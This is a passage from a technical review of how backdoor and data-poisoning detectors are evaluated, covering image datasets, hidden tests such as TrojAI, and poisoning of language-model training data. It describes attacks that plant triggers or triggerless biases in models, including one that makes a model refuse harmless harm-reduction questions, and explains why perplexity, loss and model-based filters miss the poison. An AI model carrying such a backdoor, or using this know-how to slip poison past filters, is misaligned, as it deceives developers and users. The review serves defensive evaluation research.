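Class imbalance makes detection harder because a model trained on imbalanced data favours the largest class. It predicts that class for many clean images, even after they are slightly altered, so a stable prediction becomes weak evidence of a trigger. For a related reason, Confusion Training can mistake clean samples from the largest class for poison, because a model that predicts that class by default matches their labels.

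RPP held up better than the older methods in most of these tests, though its detection rate against Adap-Patch fell from 92.2% with equal classes to 42.8% at an imbalance of 200 to 1. The comparison somewhat favours RPP, because Lin and colleagues designed it for unequal classes but ran the other detectors with their recommended settings and no extra tuning for imbalance. This is a fair test of the published versions, but it doesn't show how well the other detectors could do if tuned for imbalance.

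### How long and how the model trains

Most detectors use a model that the developer trains on the suspect data, so training choices affect the score even when the dataset and detector stay the same. Lin and colleagues ran RPP on the same kind of CIFAR-10 model after different amounts of training. After 20 passes through the data, RPP caught 88.1% of the BadNets poison with an FPR of 9.8%. After 100 passes, it caught 98.5% with an FPR of 4.5%. The longer training gave RPP a clearer signal because it strengthened the backdoor, raising the ASR from 82.9% to 98.8%.

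Changing the network affected RPP's false positive rate more than its detection rate. In the main comparison, its false positive rate against BadNets was 5.9%. With VGG16, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB0, it was 10.1%, 18.3% and 13.7%, while the detection rate stayed above 90%. Reporting only detection rates would leave out most of this difference.

Developers with unequal classes often adjust training so that small classes count for more. When Lin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with nine classes halved in size, RPP's detection rate rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, but its FPR rose from 3.2% to 22.2%. The two tests may have used different poison rates, so the adjustment might not explain the whole increase. Still, many developers would make this adjustment routinely, without thinking of it as part of the detector.

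Even the random seed can change the score. Tamang also ran Activation Clustering five times on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. It flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 clean pictures in the other two. He suspects that some of the trained models represented a class as two natural groups, one of them small enough to fall below the 35% limit. The average FPR was about 1.3%, which matches none of the five runs. A paper with a single run could have reported either zero or more than 3%.

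Training affects the attacks as well. *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared poisoning attacks under common conditions and found that their success was highly sensitive to the test set-up. Earlier papers had tested attacks with the same goal under different conditions, so their success rates weren't comparable. This affects detector scores too, because a detection rate measured in a laboratory where an attack barely works is weak evidence of the rate in one where the same attack works well.

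### Attacks that share a name

"BadNets" is a family of attacks more than a single test. The original used a yellow square on a stop sign, and Tamang used a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. Lin and colleagues used a chessboard pattern, but Yang, Miller and Kesidis treat BadNets and the chessboard pattern as separate attacks.

Their results suggest that the distinction is worth making. PT-RED, a model-level detector, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model mistake one class for another when added to a picture. When the attacker wanted one particular class to be mistaken for another, PT-RED detected 10% of the models with a BadNets patch and 100% of those with a chessboard. The poison rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, so the comparison isn't exact, but the type of trigger probably explains most of the gap. PT-RED assumes that the attacker adds a faint pattern to the picture, which fits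 the chessboard better than a patch that covers part of the image.

The attacker's choice of classes can affect the score just as much. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested a detector called MMBD against two forms of WaNet, both at a poison rate of 5%. MMBD recognised 90% of the compromised models when the trigger sent pictures from every other class to the target class, but none when the trigger worked on only one source class. A claim that MMBD "detects WaNet at 5% poison" is therefore incomplete without the form of the attack.

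A few correctly labelled pictures can also make a familiar attack harder to detect. In a further BadNets test, the researchers added the trigger to pictures outside the source and target classes without changing their labels, much as TaCT does with its cover samples. These pictures made up 0.1% of the dataset, the same share as the mislabelled ones. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 94% to 48%, and the rate for the best detector proposed by Yang, Miller and Kesidis fell from 96% to 70%. A paper could call this attack "BadNets at 0.1%" or "BadNets at 0.2%", depending on whether it counts the correctly labelled pictures.

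An attack's name also doesn't specify how strong the trigger is. Lin and colleagues varied trigger strength on handwritten digits with a fixed poison rate of 0.3%. A moderately strong trigger worked on 52.3% of triggered pictures, and RPP caught 73.1% of the poison. A stronger one worked on 90.5%, and RPP caught 97.2%. Researchers who choose a strong trigger to make sure the attack works will therefore tend to report a higher detection rate. Lin and colleagues did not report RPP's detection rate for triggers that worked less than half the time.

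### What shared code can and can't fix

One response to these differences is to run every detector in the same software under the same conditions. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) was an early example, comparing existing defences on the same set of backdoor attacks.

BackdoorBench, which Wu, Chen and colleagues released in 2022, does so on a much larger scale. Its first version ran eight attacks against nine defences, including Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. With five networks and four image collections, this came to about 8,000 combinations. An expanded version from 2024 includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. All of them use the same procedures for preparing data, training models and measuring results, so researchers adding a new method don't have to rebuild the older ones from their papers.

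Such a benchmark removes several of the uncertainties in the Adap-Patch comparison. Anyone can look up the poison rate, the network, the augmentation and the rule for setting each detector's threshold. Running every combination at several poison rates also makes it harder to present one favourable rate as typical. However, the first version of BackdoorBench mainly measured the accuracy and ASR of the model that each defence produced. Those figures are useful to developers, but they can't show whether two teams would have measured the same TPR.

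Sharing code also spreads any errors in it. If a benchmark adopted Tamang's version of Activation Clustering, every laboratory would find that it catches nothing on CIFAR-10 at 10% poison, but that result would reflect the program's 35% limit more than the idea of looking for clusters. A benchmark also has to choose a threshold for each detector, or a rule for setting one, and that choice can matter a lot, as BTI-DBF's results show. Publishing every sample's score would let readers apply their own thresholds.

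Fixed settings also can't show how a detector performs under other settings. If every laboratory tested on the same balanced version of CIFAR-10, they might all report that Spectral Signatures works well and miss the collapse that Lin and colleagues found after halving the size of nine classes. A developer with unequal classes, a different network or an unknown amount of poison would still need to test detectors on data like their own. Standard settings allow detectors to be compared, but the ranking may change outside those settings.

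For a conflict like the one over Adap-Patch, exchanging the poisoned datasets would be more informative than another independent test. Each team could run its own version of Spectral Signatures on the other team's exact images and labels. If both versions found most of the poison in Lin and colleagues' dataset and almost none in Qi and colleagues', the difference would come from the attack. If each version gave about the same result on both datasets, the difference would come from the detector's code or from how the teams trained their models.

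## How can the choice of attacks bias a comparison?

Two laboratories could use the same code, data and settings, agree on every detection rate, and still disagree about which detector is better because they tested different attacks. The table shows how this can happen, using CIFAR-10 results from Qi and colleagues. It gives the mean detection rates of two detectors on two selections from the eleven attacks. STRIP looks for predictions that stay certain when it blends pictures, and Activation Clustering looks for a small separate group within a class.

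| Attacks | STRIP | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Trojan, CL, Dynamic | almost 100% | 25% |
| Blend, ISSBA, WaNet | 29% | 85% |
| All eleven | 58% | 41% |

Even with accurate measurements, a researcher who tested only the first four attacks would conclude that STRIP is nearly perfect, while one who tested only the next three would find Activation Clustering 56 points better.

STRIP does well on the first four attacks because their triggers stay visible after blending, whereas Blend, ISSBA and WaNet spread faint changes over the whole picture. Activation Clustering struggles with the first four because each poisons only 150 pictures, about 3% of the target class, and clustering easily misses such a small group. ISSBA poisons 1,000 pictures and WaNet 2,500, so the two selections differ in the amount of poison as well as in the trigger. Activation Clustering's success against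 WaNet is also precarious, because the poison made up about a third of the target class, close to the 35% limit on cluster size used in these tests and in Tamang's software.

Such reversals can occur even when the attacks aren't carefully picked. Of the 165 ways to choose three of the eleven attacks, STRIP has the higher mean in 114 and Activation Clustering in 50, with one tie. Three is a realistic number, since Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences typically test between one and five attacks.

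The choice of attacks matters less for a detector whose results vary little between attacks. Confusion Training caught at least 96% of the poison from each attack, so no selection from this list could make it look weak. SentiNet's results range from 1.4% to 100%. Its mean on BadNets, Trojan, TaCT and Adap-Patch is 98.6%, compared with 94% for SPECTRE, but SPECTRE's mean over the full list is nearly twice SentiNet's.

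### How a list becomes lopsided

The simplest way to bias a comparison is to include several near-copies of one attack. STRIP's mean detection rate is 52% across one test on BadNets and one on WaNet. If an evaluator adds nine near-copies of BadNets that STRIP detects at the same rate, the mean rises to 91%, but STRIP still misses almost all the WaNet poison. Averaging within each family of attacks first, and then across families, would prevent this.

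Which attacks belong together isn't always obvious. STRIP gets similar results on BadNets and Trojan, but Spectral Signatures caught all the poison from BadNets and less than a fifth from Trojan. An evaluator can group attacks by how the trigger looks, how the attacker labels the pictures or how the network represents the pictures, and each grouping gives a different average. Publishing the score for every attack lets readers calculate averages with their own groupings.

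A list can also suit the method that its authors propose. Three of the attacks that Qi and colleagues used, TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, target latent separation. Four of the seven rival detectors rely on it, but Confusion Training doesn't score samples by it. Leaving the three attacks out changes the comparison considerably:

| Detector | Mean TPR, all eleven attacks | Mean TPR without the three |
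|---|---|---|
| Confusion Training | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| SPECTRE | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| SCAn | 69.7% | 95.9% |

SCAn trails Confusion Training by 29 points on the full list and by less than 4 on the shorter one. The three attacks belong in the suite because a real attacker could use them, but the main comparison has no similar group aimed at Confusion Training. Qi and colleagues separately tested Confusion Training on two attacks chosen to challenge its assumption. Including those two would lower Confusion Training's mean only to 96.8%, but we can't tell how the ranking would change without the other detectors' results on them.

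This kind of bias can arise without bad intentions, because researchers often design a detector to catch attacks that older ones miss and then test it on those same attacks.

Tuning a detector on the test attacks also inflates its score. Suppose a team tries 20 thresholds that are equally good, and chance shifts each measured mean by about 3 points. If the team reports the best of the 20 results, that score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The error is larger if the team picks the best threshold separately for each attack, because each choice then benefits from chance.

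Qi and colleagues used one set of settings for Confusion Training in their main tests, including six rounds of training and a fixed weight for the wrong labels. This is better than adjusting the settings for each attack, but shared settings can still be tuned to the suite if researchers choose them after seeing results on the same attacks. When Qi and colleagues tried other networks, they optimised the settings for each one, so those results show how well the method can work after tuning rather than what a developer would get on a first attempt.

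### What 183 papers tested

The review by Abad and colleagues shows how common some of these faults are. They collected papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences on AI and security, and added STRIP and one other older method because many papers compare against them.

BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, are the most common test attacks, and most of the tests use visible triggers and wrong labels. The newest of the five most common attacks is SIG, which was presented at a conference in 2019, though Abad and colleagues date it to 2021. A new detector can therefore do well on the usual attacks without being tested on anything from the past several years. Newer attacks aren't necessarily harder to detect, but researchers have had less time to build detectors around them.

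The choice of data is similarly narrow. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset, and only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of the defences use MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that 73% use only those two. The first claim is more plausible, since they also report that most papers use three datasets.

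About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, with about 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. This doesn't fit the introduction's claim that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. These percentages don't measure how hard the researchers tried to break their own methods.

The review covers much more than poison detection. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and 33% intervene during training, while fewer than 5% work before training. Many papers report only whether the backdoor still works. The figures therefore reflect practice in the wider field, which may differ from practice among researchers who build detectors for training sets.

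### What changed on harder datasets

Abad and colleagues also ran their own tests of 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four networks and five attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus. They kept each defence's default settings and mostly measured the resulting model's ASR and clean accuracy, not the detection rate. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

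PDB, a defence that intervenes during training, kept clean accuracy near 99% and the ASR below 10% on MNIST, but it didn't finish within ten hours on ImageNet. NAD, which repairs a model by training it to imitate a second one, was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but badly damaged the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Only Meta-Sift, the method for finding clean samples, worked well on ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%.

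Yet Meta-Sift was one of the worst on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results, in percent, averaged over the networks and attacks. AIBD is another defence that works on finished models.

| Defence | ASR at 1% poison | ASR at 5% poison | ASR at 20% poison | Clean accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 69.1 |
| NAD | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 68.3 |
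| PDB | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 71.6 |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| AIBD | 0.1 | 17.4 | 23.1 | 3.6 |

AIBD has the lowest ASR at 1% and 5% poison, but only because it destroys almost everything the model learned, including the backdoor. The resulting model gets 96% of ordinary pictures wrong.

NAD and PDB appear to work better at 5% poison than at 1%, probably because the averages at higher rates leave out Narcissus, the hardest attack to stop. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can poison at most one whole class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues found that on this dataset most defences either failed to stop Narcissus or wrecked the model's accuracy.

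A summary across datasets can mislead in a similar way. Abad and colleagues measured how far each defence's ASR on each dataset was from its average across all datasets. Of the three defences with the most consistent results, two reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to nearly zero, and the third, PDB, produced no ImageNet result.

In a smaller test of detectors for whole models, they poisoned ten models and ran Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. The detectors recognised successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across different networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. All three detectors would have looked more reliable if the suite had contained only BadNets.

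Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made some defences look worse than they could be, and that their choice of 15 defences could be criticised as cherry-picking. Their results are better evidence that rankings change between datasets than of which defence is best.

They mainly recommend choosing varied attacks over a larger number of attacks. A suite should include old and new attacks, simple and difficult ones, and triggers that are hard to spot in different ways. WaNet, for instance, is hard to see in the picture but leaves traces in the latent representations, while Adap-Blend does the opposite. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well their test attacks were hidden. Simple attacks remain necessary because a defence that works against difficult ones can still fail on BadNets, as one clustering method did in these experiments, leaving an ASR of 93.8%.

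They also ask researchers to give every method the same tuning effort, repeat each run, measure running time and test on unpoisoned data. To save computation, they propose standard protocols and a public list of baseline results. This would make papers easier to compare, but researchers could also easily tune their methods to a fixed public list. Researchers would need to replace some of the attacks regularly or keep some secret.

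### How much eleven successes prove

Even without any tuning, a short list supports only a weak conclusion about other attacks. If a detector's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it succeeds $n$ times in a row is $p^n$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with $n$ successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | True rate is at least |
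|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 11 | 76% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 150 | 98% |

A detector that catches all 150 poisoned pictures of one attack has a detection rate of at least 98% against that attack. Confusion Training passed all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, but it may still fail on almost a quarter of similar ones. SPECTRE passed ten of eleven, which only shows that it would pass at least 64% of similar attacks. To show that a detector passes 95% of attacks, an evaluator would need to test it on 59 attacks and see no failures.

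Both calculations assume independent results, which is doubtful even for the pictures, because all 150 go through the same trained model. A detector that first picks out suspicious classes may catch all of them or none. The 98% therefore applies more to other pictures in the same run than to a new run. If the evaluator counts runs instead, three successes out of three show only that at least 37% of runs would succeed.

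A list of tests provides less evidence when some are near-copies of others. SCR, the detector that removes everything normal from a sample's representation, passed all 30 of its tests, which would imply a success rate of at least 90% if the tests were independent. They used twelve attacks, nine of them on three datasets each. If success on one dataset largely predicts success on the others, the evidence is closer to twelve successes, and the lower bound falls to 78%.

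The calculation for attacks also assumes that the evaluator drew them at random from all the attacks the detector might face. Nobody does this or has a complete list to draw from. Researchers choose attacks that are well known, have published code and work reliably. The 76% bound therefore applies to a hypothetical population of attacks that resemble the eleven.

A real attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose a detector stops 95% of all possible attacks. It has a 57% chance of stopping all eleven attacks in a random sample, so a perfect record would be unsurprising. But an attacker who knew which 5% worked would get past it every time, rather than one time in twenty. Testing more random attacks would give a more accurate estimate of the 95%, but it wouldn't make that attacker's task any harder.

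### Held-out attacks and fixed settings

A researcher can at least avoid tuning a detector to the attacks used to test it by holding some attacks out. They design the detector and choose its settings using the other attacks, then test it once on the held-out ones. If they change the detector after seeing those results, those attacks no longer count as held out.

It is best to hold out whole families of attacks. If a developer chose STRIP over Activation Clustering because of its results on BadNets, CL and Dynamic, testing it on Trojan would seem to confirm the choice, because STRIP catches all of Trojan's poison too. Testing it on Blend, ISSBA and WaNet, which have faint triggers, would show that it misses most of their poison.

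Before the test, the researcher also has to fix everything that affects what the detector flags, including the threshold or target false positive rate, the trusted samples, the network and the rule for choosing suspicious classes. A detector that needs the poison rate would have to use a guess, rather than the true rate that Qi and colleagues gave Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE.

Tests by other researchers can work like held-out attacks, because they include attacks and settings that the detector's designers didn't choose. Confusion Training passed all 20 of its original tests on two datasets, but passed 23 of 30 (77%) when the designers of SCR tested it. SCR is a competing detector, so its designers weren't neutral, and they may have known less about how to run Confusion Training well. An organisation without its own detector would be a better judge, especially if it kept the test data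 secret.

### What hidden tests showed

The largest set of hidden tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The programme concentrated on detectors that judge whether a finished model is clean or compromised. Its scores show how these detectors perform when researchers can't see the test. They don't directly measure the TPR of a detector that screens a dataset, because finding poisoned samples in training data was outside the programme's initial scope.

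The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They included image classifiers, language models and malware detectors. In a typical round, the teams received a set of training models and submitted a finished program, which NIST ran offline on hidden test models. NIST limited how often teams could submit, and ran the best programs on another holdout set.

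Each program gave a probability that a model was compromised. One of the scores was the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that model $i$ is compromised, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is compromised and 0 if it is clean. Answering 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.69, and confident wrong answers give a much larger loss. The organisers later put weight on the AUROC as well, so that a detector could get credit for ranking models correctly even if its probabilities were badly scaled. However, the AUROC doesn't test whether the team could choose a good threshold in advance.

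The hidden sets exposed overfitting, in which a detector learns peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In an image-classification round from February 2021, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and was the first to reach the round's target. A comparison using only the training models would have ranked it below the team's three earlier submissions.

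Reese and colleagues also checked whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. That should have made scores much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which gave teams no feedback. The submissions examined from that round showed no such gap, which suggests that the secrecy and the limit on submissions worked, at least in that round.

Detectors often did badly on models from other rounds. The organisers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. In the second of these rounds, the ARM-UCSD team did slightly better than a team led by the research institute SRI. But SRI's detector did somewhat better on the models from the other two rounds, so a different test set would again have changed the ranking. One team's detectors did generalise more broadly as the programme went on.

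A hidden test can still be unrepresentative. In a language-model round in April 2024, NIST included a compromised model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the twelve hidden models. The evaluators then replaced the compromised models with others that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less often. The four detectors' results then varied widely, and the worst performed close to random guessing.

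The perfect scores were weaker evidence than they looked. If half of the twelve models were compromised, as was usual in the programme, each detector recognised only six. For six successes out of six, the formula above gives a lower bound of just 61% on the true detection rate. The round also had no holdout set, and the evaluators picked each team's best submission by its test score.

Weak backdoors made less difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the evaluators made a similar substitution and the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. So the effect of leaving out weak backdoors has to be measured for each kind of model.

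Running a hidden test of detectors that screen training data would probably be practical, at least for small images. Qi and colleagues screened CIFAR-10 on one graphics card in 150 minutes with Confusion Training and 77 minutes with Spectral Signatures. Running Confusion Training three times on each of 59 attacks would take about 18 days on the same card. Finding 59 attacks that differ enough to count separately would be harder, since even the expanded BackdoorBench has code for only 20.

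## Can poisoned text for language models be measured in the same way?

The TPR and FPR formulas work for both text and pictures, as long as the evaluator knows which texts the attacker planted. The texts may be the documents a language model is first trained on, or the instruction-and-answer pairs used to fine-tune it, such as a request to summarise a review followed by a good summary. Both kinds of data can give a detector less information than labelled pictures do.

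Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn, SPECTRE and SCR all compare samples that share a label. A text classifier's training data has labels too, but documents and written answers usually don't. A developer could treat the whole dataset as one class, but the poison would then make up a much smaller share of it. The 150 poisoned pictures in the CIFAR-10 example are about 3% of their class, so the averages of the clean and poisoned samples would have to be about 14 standard deviations apart to meet the condition that Tran and colleagues proved for Spectral Signatures. Without labels, the same pictures are 0.3% of one large class, and the averages would have to be about 45 standard deviations apart. The ordinary variation would also be larger, because a recipe and a legal letter differ far more than two airplanes do.

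Triggers in text are also more varied. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that range from single words to long templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages. It suggests thinking of a trigger as a condition instead of a particular string.

Some attacks have no trigger, and their poisoned texts can each look harmless. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, trained a model to set children's poems in the United States even when the title gave no hint of a place. It did so in 76% of its poems, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. A single poem set in Hawaii has nothing wrong with it, so the bias is visible only across many poems.

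### Filtering by perplexity and by loss

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a text of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random characters have a much higher perplexity than predictable prose. A high-perplexity filter scores every training text with a trusted model and flags the texts with the highest scores. It would probably catch the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted.

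A detector called ONION looks for inserted trigger words by removing a word from a sentence and measuring how far the perplexity falls, since removing a nonsense word makes the rest easier to predict. *Cordyceps* (2026) used 500 clean samples to set the threshold of a version of ONION for an FPR of 5%. Only 25 of those samples lie above the threshold, so the true FPR could easily be 3% or 7%.

A high-loss filter scores the answer instead. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and measures how badly it predicts each answer $y$ when given its instruction $x$:

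$$\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ln P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the natural logarithm of the answer's perplexity, given the instruction. The filter comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). In their experiments, accuracy on ordinary validation data rose much faster during training than the poison's effect did. Poisoned samples may therefore have a high loss early in training, before the model has learned the behaviour the attacker wants.

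### The BenchDoor test

Both filters did badly in a test from October 2026. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, consider an attacker who releases training data that plants a backdoor and also improves a model's score on a public benchmark. The better score gives developers a reason to use the data. The researchers poisoned three datasets:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions. The trigger is an option label written "(A)" instead of "A.", and the backdoor makes the model choose the first option.
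- TweetEval has tweets labelled by sentiment. Any text about AI is a trigger, and the backdoor makes the model label it negative.
- FalseReject has harmless questions on sensitive topics. Questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs are triggers, and the backdoor makes the model refuse to answer.

The poison rates were 5%, 10% and 2%. When the attacker poisoned only the training data, the backdoors worked on at least 91% of triggered inputs.

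Wu and colleagues computed the perplexity of each input with GPT-2, a small early language model. For the loss, they used a model they had fine-tuned on the poisoned data for two passes. They compared the poisoned samples with an equal number of clean ones, treating a higher score as more suspicious. The TPR in the table is for high perplexity at an FPR of at most 5%.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | TPR, perplexity | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, loss |
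|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The perplexity filter did worse than random flagging on all three datasets. In an MMLU training set of 20,000 samples, 1,000 of them poisoned, the filter would catch 28 poisoned samples and discard up to 950 clean ones.

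Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, while an AUROC near zero means that the score separates poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. On TweetEval and FalseReject, a randomly chosen poisoned sample had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one in fewer than one in 2,000 pairs, so the filter flagged clean samples instead of poisoned ones.

This probably happened because the model had already learned the backdoor. "Negative" or a standard refusal is easy to predict once the model associates it with the trigger, while the clean answers vary. Measuring the loss earlier in training might have given a different ranking.

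Flagging the lowest scores instead would turn each AUROC into one minus its value. This gives 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000 for loss, and 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916 for perplexity. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but these reversed figures aren't a fair test of a detector, because the evaluator would have chosen the direction using the true labels, which a defender doesn't have. An evaluator who always picks the better direction can also never report an AUROC below 0.5, so even random scores would tend to look slightly useful.

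Whether a filter should flag high or low values can also depend on the attack. A nonsense trigger word raises a text's perplexity, so a filter for low perplexity would miss it. A filter could flag both extremes, but splitting a total FPR of 5% evenly would leave only 2.5% for each. A fair test of the reversed loss filter would need held-out attacks, with the direction and the amount of training fixed beforehand. The idea deserves such a test because it has a plausible explanation and the separation was nearly complete, although Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

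The perplexity result is less promising because the filter may have detected generated text rather than poison. The clean tweets were real, whereas the tweets about AI came from a generated pool, and GPT-2 probably predicts generated text more easily than slang and typing errors. On MMLU, where the poisoned samples were existing questions with altered option labels, the medians were close. Chaudhari and colleagues also measured an average perplexity of 7.8 for their generated poisoned answers, compared with 14.1 for clean ones. A filter that removes low-perplexity text might therefore discard harmless generated text, which many developers deliberately add to their training data.

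Fixed perplexity thresholds are no more reliable. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) flags texts with a GPT-2 perplexity below 5 or above 100 to protect a model that grades answers. Judging by the medians, that rule would flag more than half of the clean tweets in TweetEval and less than half of the poisoned ones.

Detectors that learn what normal text looks like can fail too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on instructions alone, answers alone and complete pairs. Most combinations of detector and input found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which requires a TPR of at least 23% even with perfect precision. It missed most of the poison, so its TPR was between 23% and 50%. The poisoned pairs were on topic and well written, so they contained little that an anomaly detector could flag.

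### Poison without a trigger

A suite for language models should also vary attacks that have no trigger. *PoisonForge*, a benchmark from May 2026 by Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), does this systematically. The attacker wants a model to insert certain content whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless examples and usually 10 poisoned ones. They varied four features of the poison:

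- the type of content, which was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name
- whether the model should always insert the same item or any item from a category
- whether each poisoned answer contained the content once or five times
- whether the answers were about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long

They measured the ASR, the share of outputs on the target task that contained the content, and the spillover rate, the same share on other tasks. They also checked general ability with three standard tests. On the poem task, 11 of the 12 models had an ASR above 70% in their most vulnerable setting. Across all models and settings for medium-length poems, the mean ASR was 38.8%, the mean spillover rate was 0.47%, and scores on the standard tests changed by about one point.

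Poison that mentioned a fixed item five times per answer produced a mean ASR of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for poison that mentioned it once. In the category attack with years, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models then used 39 on average. A developer who filtered out only texts containing the years seen in the model's output might therefore remove many clean texts and still miss some of the poison.

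*PoisonForge* describes its poisoned examples as indistinguishable from harmless ones, but it doesn't test this with a detector and leaves the evaluation of defences to later work. In the fixed-item setting, the planted word appears in capitals, so even a simple search might find it. Five mentions may also be easier to detect than one, so a test should measure the ASR and the TPR for the same setting.

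Adding detectors to the benchmark would require a change to its data. The 1,000 harmless examples come from 20 other tasks, so when the attacker targets poems, every poem request in the training set is poisoned. A filter that discarded every poem request would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero without detecting anything suspicious about the poems. Adding ordinary poems to the clean data would make the test meaningful. *Localize-and-Detect*, by Sun and colleagues, doesn't provide such a test, because it evaluates models and tasks rather than training examples.

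### Language models as filters

A developer can also ask a language model to rate each training sample. Chaudhari and colleagues had Qwen2-32B rate samples for bias from 1 to 10. The poisoned samples were product-review summaries with a planted advertisement, and their scores were distributed much like those of clean samples. But the clean samples came from other tasks, such as news summaries. The test shows that a single cutoff for all tasks would fail, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell a summary with an advertisement from a clean summary of the same review.

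They also tried existing classifiers on poisoned and clean answers to the same requests. A toxicity classifier gave both groups a score of 0%. A sentiment measure rated 61.4% of the clean answers as negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones, so a filter for negative language would mostly discard clean data. It rated 19.0% of the poisoned answers as positive, compared with 3.1% of the clean ones, perhaps because advertisements use positive language. Flagging positive answers would give a TPR of 19% and an FPR of 3.1%. At the study's poison rate of 0.25%, only about 1.5% of the flags would be correct, and again one would be choosing whether to flag positive or negative answers after seeing the results.

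Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a filter could look for the planted bias if the defender knew what it was. They suggest writing rules for each task instead. One rule might forbid a review summary from recommending another product, and another might require code to use only approved libraries. A language model would check each sample against the rules and send suspicious ones to a person. They don't test this proposal. An evaluator who did would have to write the rules before choosing the attacks, so that knowledge of the planted bias didn't shape the rules.

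A language model's ratings can still help decide which samples to inspect first. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), 5 of the 7 samples that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most concerning were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 12.5%, compared with 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. These figures are precisions on very few samples and don't measure what share of all poisoned samples the model found.

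Factual and logical errors are also hard to detect. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a public service that feeds AI crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three researchers reviewed 322 of its documents using a checklist and found at least one defect in 219. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Six language models received the same checklist, but their agreement with the human verdicts was only between 0.16 and 0.57. A developer who used one of these models to find faulty documents would therefore make many mistakes, though kappa alone doesn't show how many would be false alarms.

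### Is a poisoned sample still the right unit?

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that its poisoning attack survived all 11 data-level defences tested. Given such results, the share of poisoned samples caught may not be the right measure when no single sample matters much.

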